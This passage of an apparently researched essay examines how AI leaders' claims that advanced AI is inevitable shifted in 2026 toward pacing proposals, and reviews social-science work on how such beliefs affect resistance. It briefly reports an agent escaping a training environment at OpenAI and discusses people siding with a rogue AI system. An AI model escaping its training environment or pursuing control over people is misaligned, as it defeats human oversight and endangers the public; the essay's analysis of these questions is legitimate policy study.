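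Amodei's two reasons, faster progress and escaped agents, both concern how dangerous AI is. But his objection in January had been that authoritarian states would not stop and nobody could make them, and the new reasons remove that obstacle only if they frighten Beijing as well as Washington. The obstacle is still in the September essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In January he had also wanted democracies to use their lead to proceed more cautiously, so the two essays set roughly the same limit. He now wants to use more of that lead. He had written in January that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so a delay of a year or two would double the wait, which is hard to describe as a slight moderation.

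### What he now proposes, and what he still rules out

The September plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order. In one, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that the evaluators can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. In another, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the plan did not mean halting the training of models.

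On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined what a law might contain: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and powers to pace development as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to improve later models for 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

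Anthropic took smaller steps itself. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how long these measures would delay AI progress. The 60-to-90-day rule would delay AI that can do all of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day rule would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if Anthropic kept to it throughout. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are median results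 from a model with wide uncertainty, and they leave out most of Amodei's other principles, but they suggest that the waiting period alone would cause a much shorter delay than the year or two Amodei had hoped for.

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, AI will bring great benefits, and companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns whether a pause is feasible, and it applies only if democracies pause alone. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he treats Anthropic's participation as a choice, though he thinks nobody can control whether the technology arrives.

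Lifland disagrees with Amodei about the pause. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States will probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume, as slowly as it safely could, only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he makes the pace of American AI development depend less on them. They disagree largely about whether an American pause, which has never been tried, would change what China does.

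### Altman, Musk and the proposal for agreed limits

Musk replied "Dario is right" within about an hour of the September essay. Berkowitz notes that Musk had stayed out of the industry's previous calls for a slowdown. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk also repeated his warning that AGI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

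Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same access. In the post, which Wheatley (2026) reproduces in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he also said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Like Amodei, he was unwilling to call for a halt. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports him saying that pacing does not mean stopping innovation.

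OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman worry about control even if researchers solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control".

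OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of four is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as someone guessing among four equally likely options. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where that limit lies, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until somebody settles these points, a company can endorse the idea without changing its plans.

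Even so, Altman's language has changed a great deal since 2015. He and Brockman write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. If every laboratory made that promise and kept it, superintelligence would be optional. They also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so for now they intend to go on. They argue for shared rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came at "a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading company can stop for a while, and the competitive disadvantage helps explain why OpenAI wants its rivals to accept the same limits.

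### Leaders who oppose slowing down

Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the warnings. In a CBS interview that September, he said there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He called the people making such predictions irresponsible and suspected them of "ulterior reasons". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang accepts some safety concerns as legitimate but sees safety mainly as a problem for engineers. He wants courts and regulators to apply existing laws before anyone writes new ones for AI.

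Huang's advice was to "go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", which makes sense only if people can choose the speed. He did not say that nobody could slow AI. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so he has an obvious interest in how fast AI develops.

A few days later the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of causing societal collapse. Huang replied that the figure had no scientific basis. Hinton had himself called such estimates a "wild guess", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). But a 0% chance is also an estimate, and a more confident one. Huang also argued that the predictions do harm, because young people who expect AI to take their jobs may not go to college. That is plausible, but it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that inevitability talk weakens resistance,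 because both are claims about how forecasts change behaviour.

President Trump likewise treats the pace of AI as a choice. "Whoever wins AI, WINS," he posted that month, adding that he would not "stifle growth" and would keep America ahead of China. On the day of Amodei's essay, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, promoted the argument that adversaries would catch up if America slowed down. He then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, which also assumes that they could. If they did not, Berkowitz quotes him as saying, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in the companies' favour.

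The main statements compare as follows. "Implied" means that the speaker's words make sense only on that assumption.

| Date | Speaker | Can people stop advanced AI? | Can they slow it? | Should they slow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Almost certainly not | No view given | No view given |
| January 2026 | Amodei | No | Slightly | Slightly |
| September 2026 | Amodei | Not by democracies alone | Yes, within the lead over China | Yes |
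| September 2026 | Altman, Musk, Hassabis | No view given | Yes (implied) | Yes |
| September 2026 | Trump | No view given | Yes (implied) | No |
| September 2026 | Huang | No view given | Yes (implied) | Only if safety requires it |
| November 2026 | Amodei | No | Yes | Yes |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman | Yes, if every laboratory refuses (implied) | Yes | Yes, where safeguards fall short |

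After January, none of the company leaders made the futility claim, not even those most hostile to regulation. Only Amodei still said outright that a halt was infeasible.

### Who decides how fast to go

Some critics think the change in language leaves the companies as much in control as before. Part of this argument is O'Sullivan's charge that executives present politics as prediction. If AI is coming whatever anyone does, the only question left is who should build it, and each company can argue that it should.

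Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but complains that all three steps of the September plan suit Anthropic, which he thinks is winning the race, and that Amodei will revise them if they get in the company's way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

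Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fraction of what Anthropic's engineers earn, many would eventually apply for jobs there. If the industry or its funders matched those salaries, the evaluators would hardly be independent. He thinks they would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

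Amodei's November essay answers part of this by calling for a law that requires evaluators at every leading company and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further proposals that would limit the companies' control. American states should be free to pass stricter safety laws than the federal one in most areas, and a company that obeys the new rules should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness. The liability proposal counts against Huang's accusation that the companies really want relief from existing laws. Huang still has a point if he means competition law, since Amodei says that companies would need government support for some kinds of agreement on speed.

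OpenAI answers that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Neither company has explained how society would decide this, and Karpf's question about the evaluators' pay remains open. Anthropic justifies staying at the front by saying that a leading company can lead others to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz, who supports much of Amodei's legislation, objects that Anthropic's presence there also pushes other companies to build faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension but thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy.

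The proposed powers could still take important decisions away from the companies, because a government could block a training run they had planned. But Amodei does not include a general pause among the measures he wants the government to consider. Voters who favoured a pause would have to persuade their legislators that it was feasible, against the advice of Amodei, one of the people legislators are most likely to consult.

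## How a belief in inevitability could change what people do

Someone who wants AI development paused, and hears Amodei call a pause infeasible, might stop campaigning because it seems useless, or start cooperating with AI companies because they expect the companies to win. They might decide that AI isn't so bad. Or they might resent hearing that they have no choice, and campaign harder. Social scientists have theories about all of these reactions, mostly from research on elections, revolutions and new laws.

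### Whether resistance seems worth the effort

An efficacy belief is the belief that one's own action, or a group's, can affect the result. The best-known theory of why it matters comes from research on voting. One vote almost never decides an election, so voting seems to cost people more than they can expect to get from it. Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, tackled this puzzle by adding a sense of civic duty to the calculation. The same reasoning applies to resistance. A person resists if

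*pB* + *E* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that their action makes the difference, *B* is the benefit of success, *E* is the satisfaction of acting on principle, and *C* is the cost in time, money or risk. Believing that AI is inevitable lowers *p* but leaves *E* alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone values a strict AI law at 1,000 points. Writing to a legislator takes 2 points of effort and gives them 3 points of satisfaction, and its one-in-a-thousand chance of tipping the vote is worth 1 point. Running a local campaign takes 25 points of effort and gives 15 points of satisfaction, and its 2% chance of making the difference is worth 20. They do both. Then they hear a claim that advanced AI is inevitable and come to believe that each chance is only a quarter of what they thought. They still write the letter, because the satisfaction alone outweighs the effort. They drop the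 campaign, because it now offers only 20 points for 25 points of effort.

Voting and answering polls take very little effort, so a belief in inevitability should reduce them less than it reduces more demanding activism. Continued strong opposition to AI in polls therefore would not prove that inevitability claims were harmless.

Critics of the voting theory objected that it explains nothing, because a theorist can account for any act by supposing that the person found it satisfying. Ordeshook (2006) replied that nobody makes this objection when a theorist says people enter restaurants because they are hungry. But a researcher can find out whether people are hungry without watching where they go. Similarly, a fair test of the theory would ask people how strongly they feel about AI before observing what they do.

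The chance of making a difference, *p*, differs from the chance of success. A campaigner adds little to a cause that is almost certain to win or lose, and most to one that could go either way. Hearing that advanced AI is likely could therefore raise *p* for someone who had dismissed it as science fiction and saw nothing to oppose. A claim that the outcome is settled lowers *p*, but only for efforts to prevent that outcome. A person who accepts that superintelligence will arrive eventually can still hope to delay it or to pass a safety law. The claim that resistance is futile rules out those goals too, so it should discourage more people.

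For most citizens of a large country, *p* is already so small that lowering it further should hardly matter. On this theory, inevitability claims mainly affect people with influence, such as a legislator with a casting vote or an engineer whose resignation would hold up a project. But ordinary people also seem to care whether their group can succeed, even when their own part in it is negligible. *Social movements and collective behavior* (da Costa, Páez and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of earlier reviews and found that taking part in collective action correlated with belief in the group's efficacy at 0.36 and with moral conviction, which is closer to *E*, at 0.29. Both correlations are moderate, and neither shows whether the beliefs or the participation came first.

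*Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether belief in a movement comes before the intention to act. The researchers surveyed 1,427 Australians who supported action on climate change, and questioned them again six and twelve months later, though many dropped out. When people came to think that the movement could be effective, their intention to take part in lawful activism later rose. Stronger intentions also led to more belief in the movement. A discouraging message could therefore start a downward spiral, in which people do less and then have less faith in what they could achieve. The survey measured intentions, however, and people do not always carry them out.

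Some psychologists expect despair to encourage lawbreaking, because people who think letters and marches are useless may feel they have nothing to lose. Hornsey and colleagues found no link between efficacy beliefs and the intention to take radical action, which included illegal and violent acts. But only 3.9% of the supporters scored above the midpoint of the scale for radical intentions, so the survey could easily have missed a link among the few people inclined towards such action.

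### When people side with the likely winner

A person can give up resisting AI without helping it. Suppose that someone is deciding whether to side with an AI system, or with the company that owns it, in a conflict they disapprove of. If that side wins, they gain a reward *R*. If it fails, they suffer a loss *L*, such as prison or disgrace. Either way they pay a moral cost *M* for helping a side they think is wrong. Staying out of the conflict scores zero. If *q* is the chance that the AI side wins, joining it pays when

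*qR* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *M* > 0

which is the same as

*q* > (*M* + *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the person's accommodation threshold. With the illustrative values *R* = 7, *L* = 3 and *M* = 2, it is 5/10, or 0.5. Someone who puts the chance of victory at 0.45 stays out. An inevitability claim could change their mind in either of two ways.

| | Estimated chance of victory | Moral cost | Threshold | Expected payoff from joining | Joins? |
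|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the claim | 0.45 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | No |
| The claim raises the estimate | 0.55 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| The claim makes joining seem less wrong | 0.45 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.5 | Yes |

Only the change in moral cost lowers the threshold. If everyone's estimate later fell to 0.42, only the person whose moral cost had fallen would stay.

*M* could fall because the person has come to think better of the AI side, or because their own help seems to make no difference. An engineer who believes that a colleague would do the work anyway may feel less guilty about doing it, even if they think no better of the project. Altman relied on a similar thought in 2015 when he argued that if AI was going to happen anyway, somebody other than Google should build it first.

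Bribes and threats also lower the threshold. If the reward rose from 7 to 12, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33 with no change in anyone's beliefs or morals. So if researchers saw people giving in at lower odds, they would need to rule out a change in rewards before blaming inevitability claims.

Some people have no threshold, because if *M* is larger than *R*, joining leaves them worse off even when victory is certain. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses a similar moral cost to explain the Iranian revolution of 1978–79. In an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, people switch to the revolutionary side as soon as it offers them more than the government does. Many of the Shah's supporters did switch as his defeat became likely, but they didn't all switch at once, and some stayed loyal at great risk even after he had fallen. Kuran argues that those who most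 sincerely preferred the Shah held out longest because pretending otherwise was hardest for them.

The formula fits a rogue AI system better than a chatbot. A rogue system might not keep its promises after winning, which reduces the reward a sensible person would expect. With only an even chance that it would keep them, the expected reward for victory would fall from 7 to 3.5 and the threshold would rise to about 0.77. A chatbot that drafts an email is useful today whoever controls the world in ten years, so inevitability claims should have little effect on that kind of use. They should have more effect on choices that are worthwhile only if AI prevails, such as a translator's decision to retrain to check machine translations.

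### How one person's doubts can stop a group

People also watch what others do before deciding. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) bases its theory on the number or share of other people who must act before a given person will join in. This joining threshold differs from the accommodation threshold, which is a probability of victory.

Suppose ten employees of an AI company would each like to sign a public letter asking for a pause, but they differ in how many others must sign before they will. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 signs alone, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have signed. If an inevitability claim makes the first person doubt that a lone signature is worth the trouble, they wait for one other person to go first, and nobody signs. The other nine feel exactly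 as they did before, and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If the claim had instead raised the last person's threshold from 9 to 10, the average would have risen by the same amount, but nine people would still have signed.

Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot, in which each person's threshold is the number of others who must riot before they join. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, everyone riots. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person breaks a window and the other 99 look on. He points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens, though the two are nearly identical. An AI company might be just as wrong to conclude that its staff are content because they sign no petitions.

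Chance has a large effect too. Granovetter calculated what would happen in crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds were spread evenly from 0% to 99%. In just over half of them, either nobody would riot or one person would riot alone, because the people needed to start a riot had not turned up. Differences between two companies, or between two towns facing a new data centre, may therefore reveal little about how discouraged people are. Macy and Evtushenko write in *Threshold Models Revised* that Granovetter shifted attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest varies among them. Even if an experiment finds that inevitability claims have a tiny average effect, that effect could be important if it falls on the people who usually go first.

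The claim that advanced AI is inevitable may not discourage people who would resist it alone. They probably get a lot of satisfaction from acting on principle, and under the efficacy formula they are the hardest to discourage. The claim may mostly affect people in the middle, who would join a campaign that already had some support.

The theory also assumes that people are more likely to join in when they expect others to, which isn't always true. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in Hong Kong before an annual pro-democracy march. The researchers asked more than 1,200 students whether they planned to go and how many classmates they thought would. The day before the march, they told a random selection of the students how many classmates were really planning to go. Among the students they told, those who had guessed too low now expected a bigger march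 and were less likely to go, while those who had guessed too high expected a smaller one and were more likely to go. Some may have thought that a large march didn't need them, while others may have seen a small march as a better way to show commitment.

Cantoni and colleagues think that having others take part matters more to people in a one-off uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in a crackdown. Campaigns about AI in democracies are lawful and go on for years, so they more closely resemble the Hong Kong march. A campaigner who hears that others are giving up might therefore feel more needed. But the students in Hong Kong learned only that fewer people were coming. People who believe advanced AI is inevitable also expect the campaign to fail however many join, so hearing that others are giving up gives them no reason to step in.

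### What people think others want

Inevitability claims can change second-order beliefs (beliefs about what other people believe or want) as well as beliefs about technology, because "nobody can stop this" suggests that nobody important will try. *Threshold models of social influence* (2009) notes that people judge a cause's chances partly by how many others take part. If opponents of AI wrongly think they are alone, they will underestimate what they could achieve together.

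People can make this mistake about those they see every day. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises surveys by the psychologists Prentice and Miller, in which Princeton students rated their own comfort with drinking on campus and the average student's. They typically rated the average student as more comfortable than themselves, which cannot be true of students in general. One survey asked 94 students about a ban on beer kegs. Those who misjudged the majority tended to do less about the issue and feel more alienated. Again, this is only a correlation, and alienated students may have had other reasons for staying out of campus politics.

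Preference falsification means publicly expressing a view that one doesn't privately hold, because of social pressure. When people hide their views, they can mislead one another about what others believe. In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the rewards and punishments from others against the discomfort of being insincere. The rewards grow with the number of people already on that side. A government that most people privately dislike can therefore look secure for years.

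Iran seemed to be such a case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Afterwards the revolution looked inevitable, because people no longer hid their grievances and historians could find plenty of causes. If Kuran is right, neither the survival of the Shah's regime nor its fall was inevitable.

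However, the effect of expectations depends on how many people privately favour the opposition. In one of Kuran's hypothetical societies, the opposition ends up with 80% public support if people expect it to have more than half, and with none if they expect less. A widely believed claim about who will win can decide the result there. In another, fewer people privately favour the opposition. Even if everyone expected it to have 70% support, only 20% would back it, and expectations would then fall towards zero. Inevitability claims could suppress opposition to AI only if enough people privately oppose it, and debunking the claims could not create a movement by itself.

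The general public doesn't seem to be hiding its views on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that people in both major American parties think the government has done too little to regulate it. Preference falsification is more plausible inside an AI company, or in any office where promotion depends on sounding enthusiastic. But people who are candid with pollsters can still be wrong about what their neighbours think. A well-publicised poll could correct that mistake without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

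### Coming to like AI, or resenting it more

Rationalisation means coming to see an outcome as better because one expects it or because it is already in place. *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo* (2002) describes people doing this before the outcome occurs, when they care about the subject. In the efficacy formula, rationalisation reduces *B*, because stopping AI seems less valuable. It also makes siding with AI seem less wrong, which lowers the accommodation threshold.

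Reactance means valuing a freedom more, and opposing a restriction more, because the freedom is under threat. It has the opposite effects. A person who resents having AI forced on them has more to gain from stopping it, gets more satisfaction from fighting it and feels worse about giving in. If their moral cost rose from 2 to 4 in the earlier example, their threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposes that people rationalise a restriction that is certain to take effect but react against one that has even a small chance of failing. The paper tested this with proposed driving rules. If the same is true of AI, "AGI is inevitable" and "AGI is almost inevitable" could push listeners in opposite directions. A flat statement that AI is unstoppable could also provoke reactance in someone who doesn't believe it, since the effect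 depends on whether the listener is convinced. The 2002 study suggests a more gradual process, in which an outcome seems better as it becomes more likely. If someone comes to think advanced AI is 90% certain, the 2012 account therefore predicts more opposition than before, while the 2002 account predicts less.

Neither account fits AI neatly. A speed limit takes away a freedom, whereas AI gives some people new choices and takes choices from others. An illustrator whose clients all switch to image generators has more reason for reactance than a hobbyist who enjoys using them. Laurin and colleagues also suspect that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, even when those restrictions are certain. Losing control of the world to machines may be one of these, so people might talk themselves into liking AI at work but still be horrified by the idea of AI in charge.

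They also suggest that citizens rationalise a regime that seems permanent and turn against it once similar regimes fall. Kuran expects the same sudden change, but in his model the citizens had been hiding their dislike of the regime all along. A secret ballot before the uprising would distinguish the two explanations, because people who had rationalised the regime would vote for it. Anonymous surveys could similarly show whether people have rationalised advanced AI or are hiding their dislike of it.

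### What each mechanism predicts

No single measure can distinguish all these mechanisms. If activism falls while opposition in anonymous polls holds steady, people have probably stopped believing they can make a difference or are hiding their views, and rationalisation is less likely. If people become more willing to side with AI, researchers still have to ask how likely they thought each side was to win. The table shows how each mechanism would change people's behaviour if it acted alone.

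| Mechanism | Opposition in polls | Activism | Use of AI | Allegiance to an AI side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower efficacy | Little change | Falls, especially where it is costly | Little change, except that some boycotts end | Little change |
| Higher estimate of AI's chance of winning | Little change | Falls if people fear punishment by the winner | Rises where the benefit depends on AI prevailing | Rises, with the same threshold |
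| Rationalisation | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises, with a lower threshold |
| Reactance | Rises | Rises | Falls | Falls, with a higher threshold |
| Belief that others have given up | Little change | Falls among people who want company; may rise among those who feel needed | Rises where people copy others | Rises if victory looks more likely |
| Preference falsification | Falls when others can see the answers; little change in anonymous polls | Falls, but can recover suddenly | Rises where others are watching | Rises in public, but not in private |

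## Experiments and surveys on elections, new rules and climate change

To test rationalisation and reactance, psychologists have told people that an election result, a fee rise or a new law was more or less certain, and then asked how they felt about it. None of these experiments is about AI, and nearly all measure attitudes, not action. They still give some idea of how sure people have to be of an outcome before they begin to accept it.

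### Liking whatever seems likely

In *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, the psychologists Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost describe two experiments. In one, they asked 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University to fill in a short survey in the week before the American presidential election of November 2000. The survey began with a forecast from a group of experts who had supposedly predicted the last four presidential elections to within one percentage point. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51% to 43% win for Al Gore, through a tie, to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

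Republicans rated Bush more highly when the forecast favoured him, and Democrats rated Gore lower when the forecast was against him. More surprisingly, Republicans also rated Gore more highly when he seemed likely to win. Democrats did the same for Bush, but only slightly, and that result could be chance. The paper's test statistic and significance level for it don't agree, so one of them must be a misprint. People who supported neither party did not change their ratings. Kay and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people have no need to persuade themselves to like an outcome they don't much care about.

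Neutral voters did not shift, which also counts against the simpler explanation that people just like to join the winning side, because undecided voters should be the easiest to sway. But people who see a forecast that Bush will win also learn that many voters prefer him, and some may have taken that as evidence that he would make a good president.

The other experiment avoided this problem by using a decision that voters don't make. Researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees over the next three years at 20%, 50% or 80%. The change was either a rise or a cut, and either very large or very small. Students rated how desirable it would be for them personally. They rated a very large rise or cut more favourably the likelier it was, but likelihood made no difference to their ratings of a very small one. The published statistics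 imply a partial eta squared of about 0.06, which psychologists conventionally count as a medium effect.

The students preferred fee cuts to fee rises throughout, though a large rise seemed less bad to them when it was probable than when it was improbable. If people react to AI in the same way, someone who becomes convinced that AGI is likely may dislike it a little less and still vote against it.

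To check that students believed the odds, Kay and colleagues showed the same notices to another 183 students and asked how likely the change was, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average answer was 4.3 among those who had read 20%, 4.6 among those who had read 50%, and 6.0 among those who had read 80%. Students thought rises (6.2) were much more likely than cuts (3.6), whatever odds they had read. Their own expectations about universities and money affected their answers more than the trustees' estimate did.

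Some earlier attempts to find rationalisation had failed. In 1991 the psychologists McGuire and McGuire asked people to list good and bad consequences of events such as more expensive tickets for major sports matches, and found no sign of it. Kay and colleagues suggest that nobody cared enough about the tickets. The fee experiment tested this explanation by varying the stakes, and the results were consistent with it. However, Kay and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of how much students cared from the effect of the size of the fee change.

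### A certain law and a probable one

Laurin, Kay and colleagues studied laws that take away a freedom. They first had 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. All the students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

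Students told that the law was certain viewed it more favourably than students who had read only about safety, with a standardised effect of 0.26. Those told that it was probable viewed it less favourably, at −0.18. Both results are borderline. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time for the certain law and about 6% of the time for the probable one. The effects were stronger among students who drove often, at 0.41 and −0.40. Students who rarely drove showed neither reaction, much like the neutral voters in 2000.

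In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that fighting a restriction is pointless if you can do nothing about it, but if you might beat it, wanting the freedom more motivates you to fight.

The students may have been drawing reasonable conclusions about speed limits rather than trying to feel better about them. A law that the government has already settled on sounds more sensible than one that still needs a vote, because the vote suggests that somebody objects. Laurin and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 258 US residents, about a ban on using a phone while driving. Half of them read about the United States and half about India. For each country, the ban was certain, very likely, somewhat likely or not mentioned. Everyone then said how important it was to them to use a phone while driving, and how much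 it would bother them if they couldn't.

News from India made no clear difference, although the arguments for a ban were the same, which suggests that people were not only judging whether a ban was sensible. Among those who read about their own country, phoning while driving seemed less important to people told that a ban was certain and more important to those told that it was likely. People reacted about as strongly against a ban with a "quite small" chance of failing as against one with a "reasonable" chance. Based on the published statistics, the gap between the American and Indian patterns was about 0.09 in partial eta squared, somewhat larger than the effect in the fee experiment.

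The comparison with India is clever but doesn't completely rule out the other explanation. Americans might infer less about the dangers of driving in the United States from a decision by India's government than from one by their own.

The small groups are a bigger problem. The speed-limit experiment had about 25 students per group. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. The phone experiment, with about 32 people per group, was only slightly more sensitive. When small studies detect a difference, they tend to overestimate it, because a smaller one would have gone unnoticed. Laurin and colleagues also report the phone experiment's two-group comparisons as if each involved four groups, so their exact statistical significance is uncertain. The direction of the results is more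 reliable than their size, but still only moderately certain.

### How certain an outcome has to seem

In the fee experiment, students who read that a large fee rise was 80% likely disliked it less, but in the driving experiments, drivers who read that a law would probably pass disliked it more. A third group, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2004), got a different result from both. In *When to Fire*, they told students that an attractive student of the opposite sex would choose either them or a rival for a hypothetical date. A computer program then gave the odds.

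Students with a 12% or 88% chance of being chosen for a date did not change their view of the date while they waited for the result. They all read all the information they were offered, good and bad. Those who expected to lose rated the date's appeal and the importance of being chosen at 4.4 out of 7, and those who expected to win rated them at 4.3. In a later study with odds of 1.5% or 98.5%, students did adjust their opinions in advance to suit the result they expected.

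| Source | What people learned about the outcome | Attitudes before it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | A large fee change was 20%, 50% or 80% likely | More favourable as it became likelier |
| Wilson and colleagues | They had a 12% or 88% chance of a date | No change |
| Wilson and colleagues | They had a 1.5% or 98.5% chance of a date | Moved to fit the expected result |
| Laurin and colleagues | A driving law would probably pass | Less favourable |
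| Laurin and colleagues | A driving law would definitely take effect | More favourable |

Wilson and colleagues explain their results as hedging. An employee who expects to lose her job could spend six months deciding that the company is terrible, but if she is then promoted, she will enjoy the promotion less. It is safer to put off that judgment until the outcome is almost certain. The results agree with the driving experiments on outcomes that are nearly certain. They differ on less certain outcomes, about which Wilson's students kept an open mind.

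One possible explanation for the difference is that the driving laws still needed a vote, so officials could say no and citizens could ask them to. The students waiting for a date could not change the odds, and those facing a fee rise could do little to change them. If this explanation is right, people react against an outcome because somebody could still prevent it, and its exact probability matters less. That would also explain why drivers reacted about equally to a very likely ban and a somewhat likely one. None of these researchers tested the idea directly, which would require holding the odds constant and varying whether anyone still had a decision to make.

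The students in Wilson and colleagues' study also discounted the odds they read. Those shown a 12% chance of winning rated their expectation of winning at 3.2 out of 7, and those shown an 88% chance rated it at 4.4, a modest difference given the 76-point gap in the odds.

The sample limits how far this result applies. The analysis of the 12% and 88% odds covered 201 of 274 volunteers. It left out people with signs of depression, who might have found rejection upsetting, and all 26 African American students, who seemed to react differently, perhaps because the potential date in the photograph was white.

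### When the change arrives

People may rationalise a change more once it is in force than while they are waiting for it. Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies. In one, Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents just before the city banned plastic water bottles in 2014 and 50 others the following week (sample sizes from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*). The later group viewed the ban more favourably. But Laurin recruited these people through Facebook, and two small groups of volunteers might have differed anyway.

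The next study followed smokers in Ontario, which banned smoking in public parks and on restaurant and bar patios in 2015. All of them had already reported how much of their smoking they did in such places. Two days before the ban, 127 answered the question again, and their reports had not changed. Another 121 answered two days after the ban and said they had smoked less there than they had originally reported. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories so that the law would seem less of a loss. They might also have been reluctant to admit how often they had done something that was now illegal.

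The strongest of the three studies followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's first inauguration, and Laurin registered the design and analysis in advance. Participants gave their views in December 2016, in the week before the inauguration, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about Trump as had become more negative. This ratio does not measure how much their views changed, and the changes may have been small.

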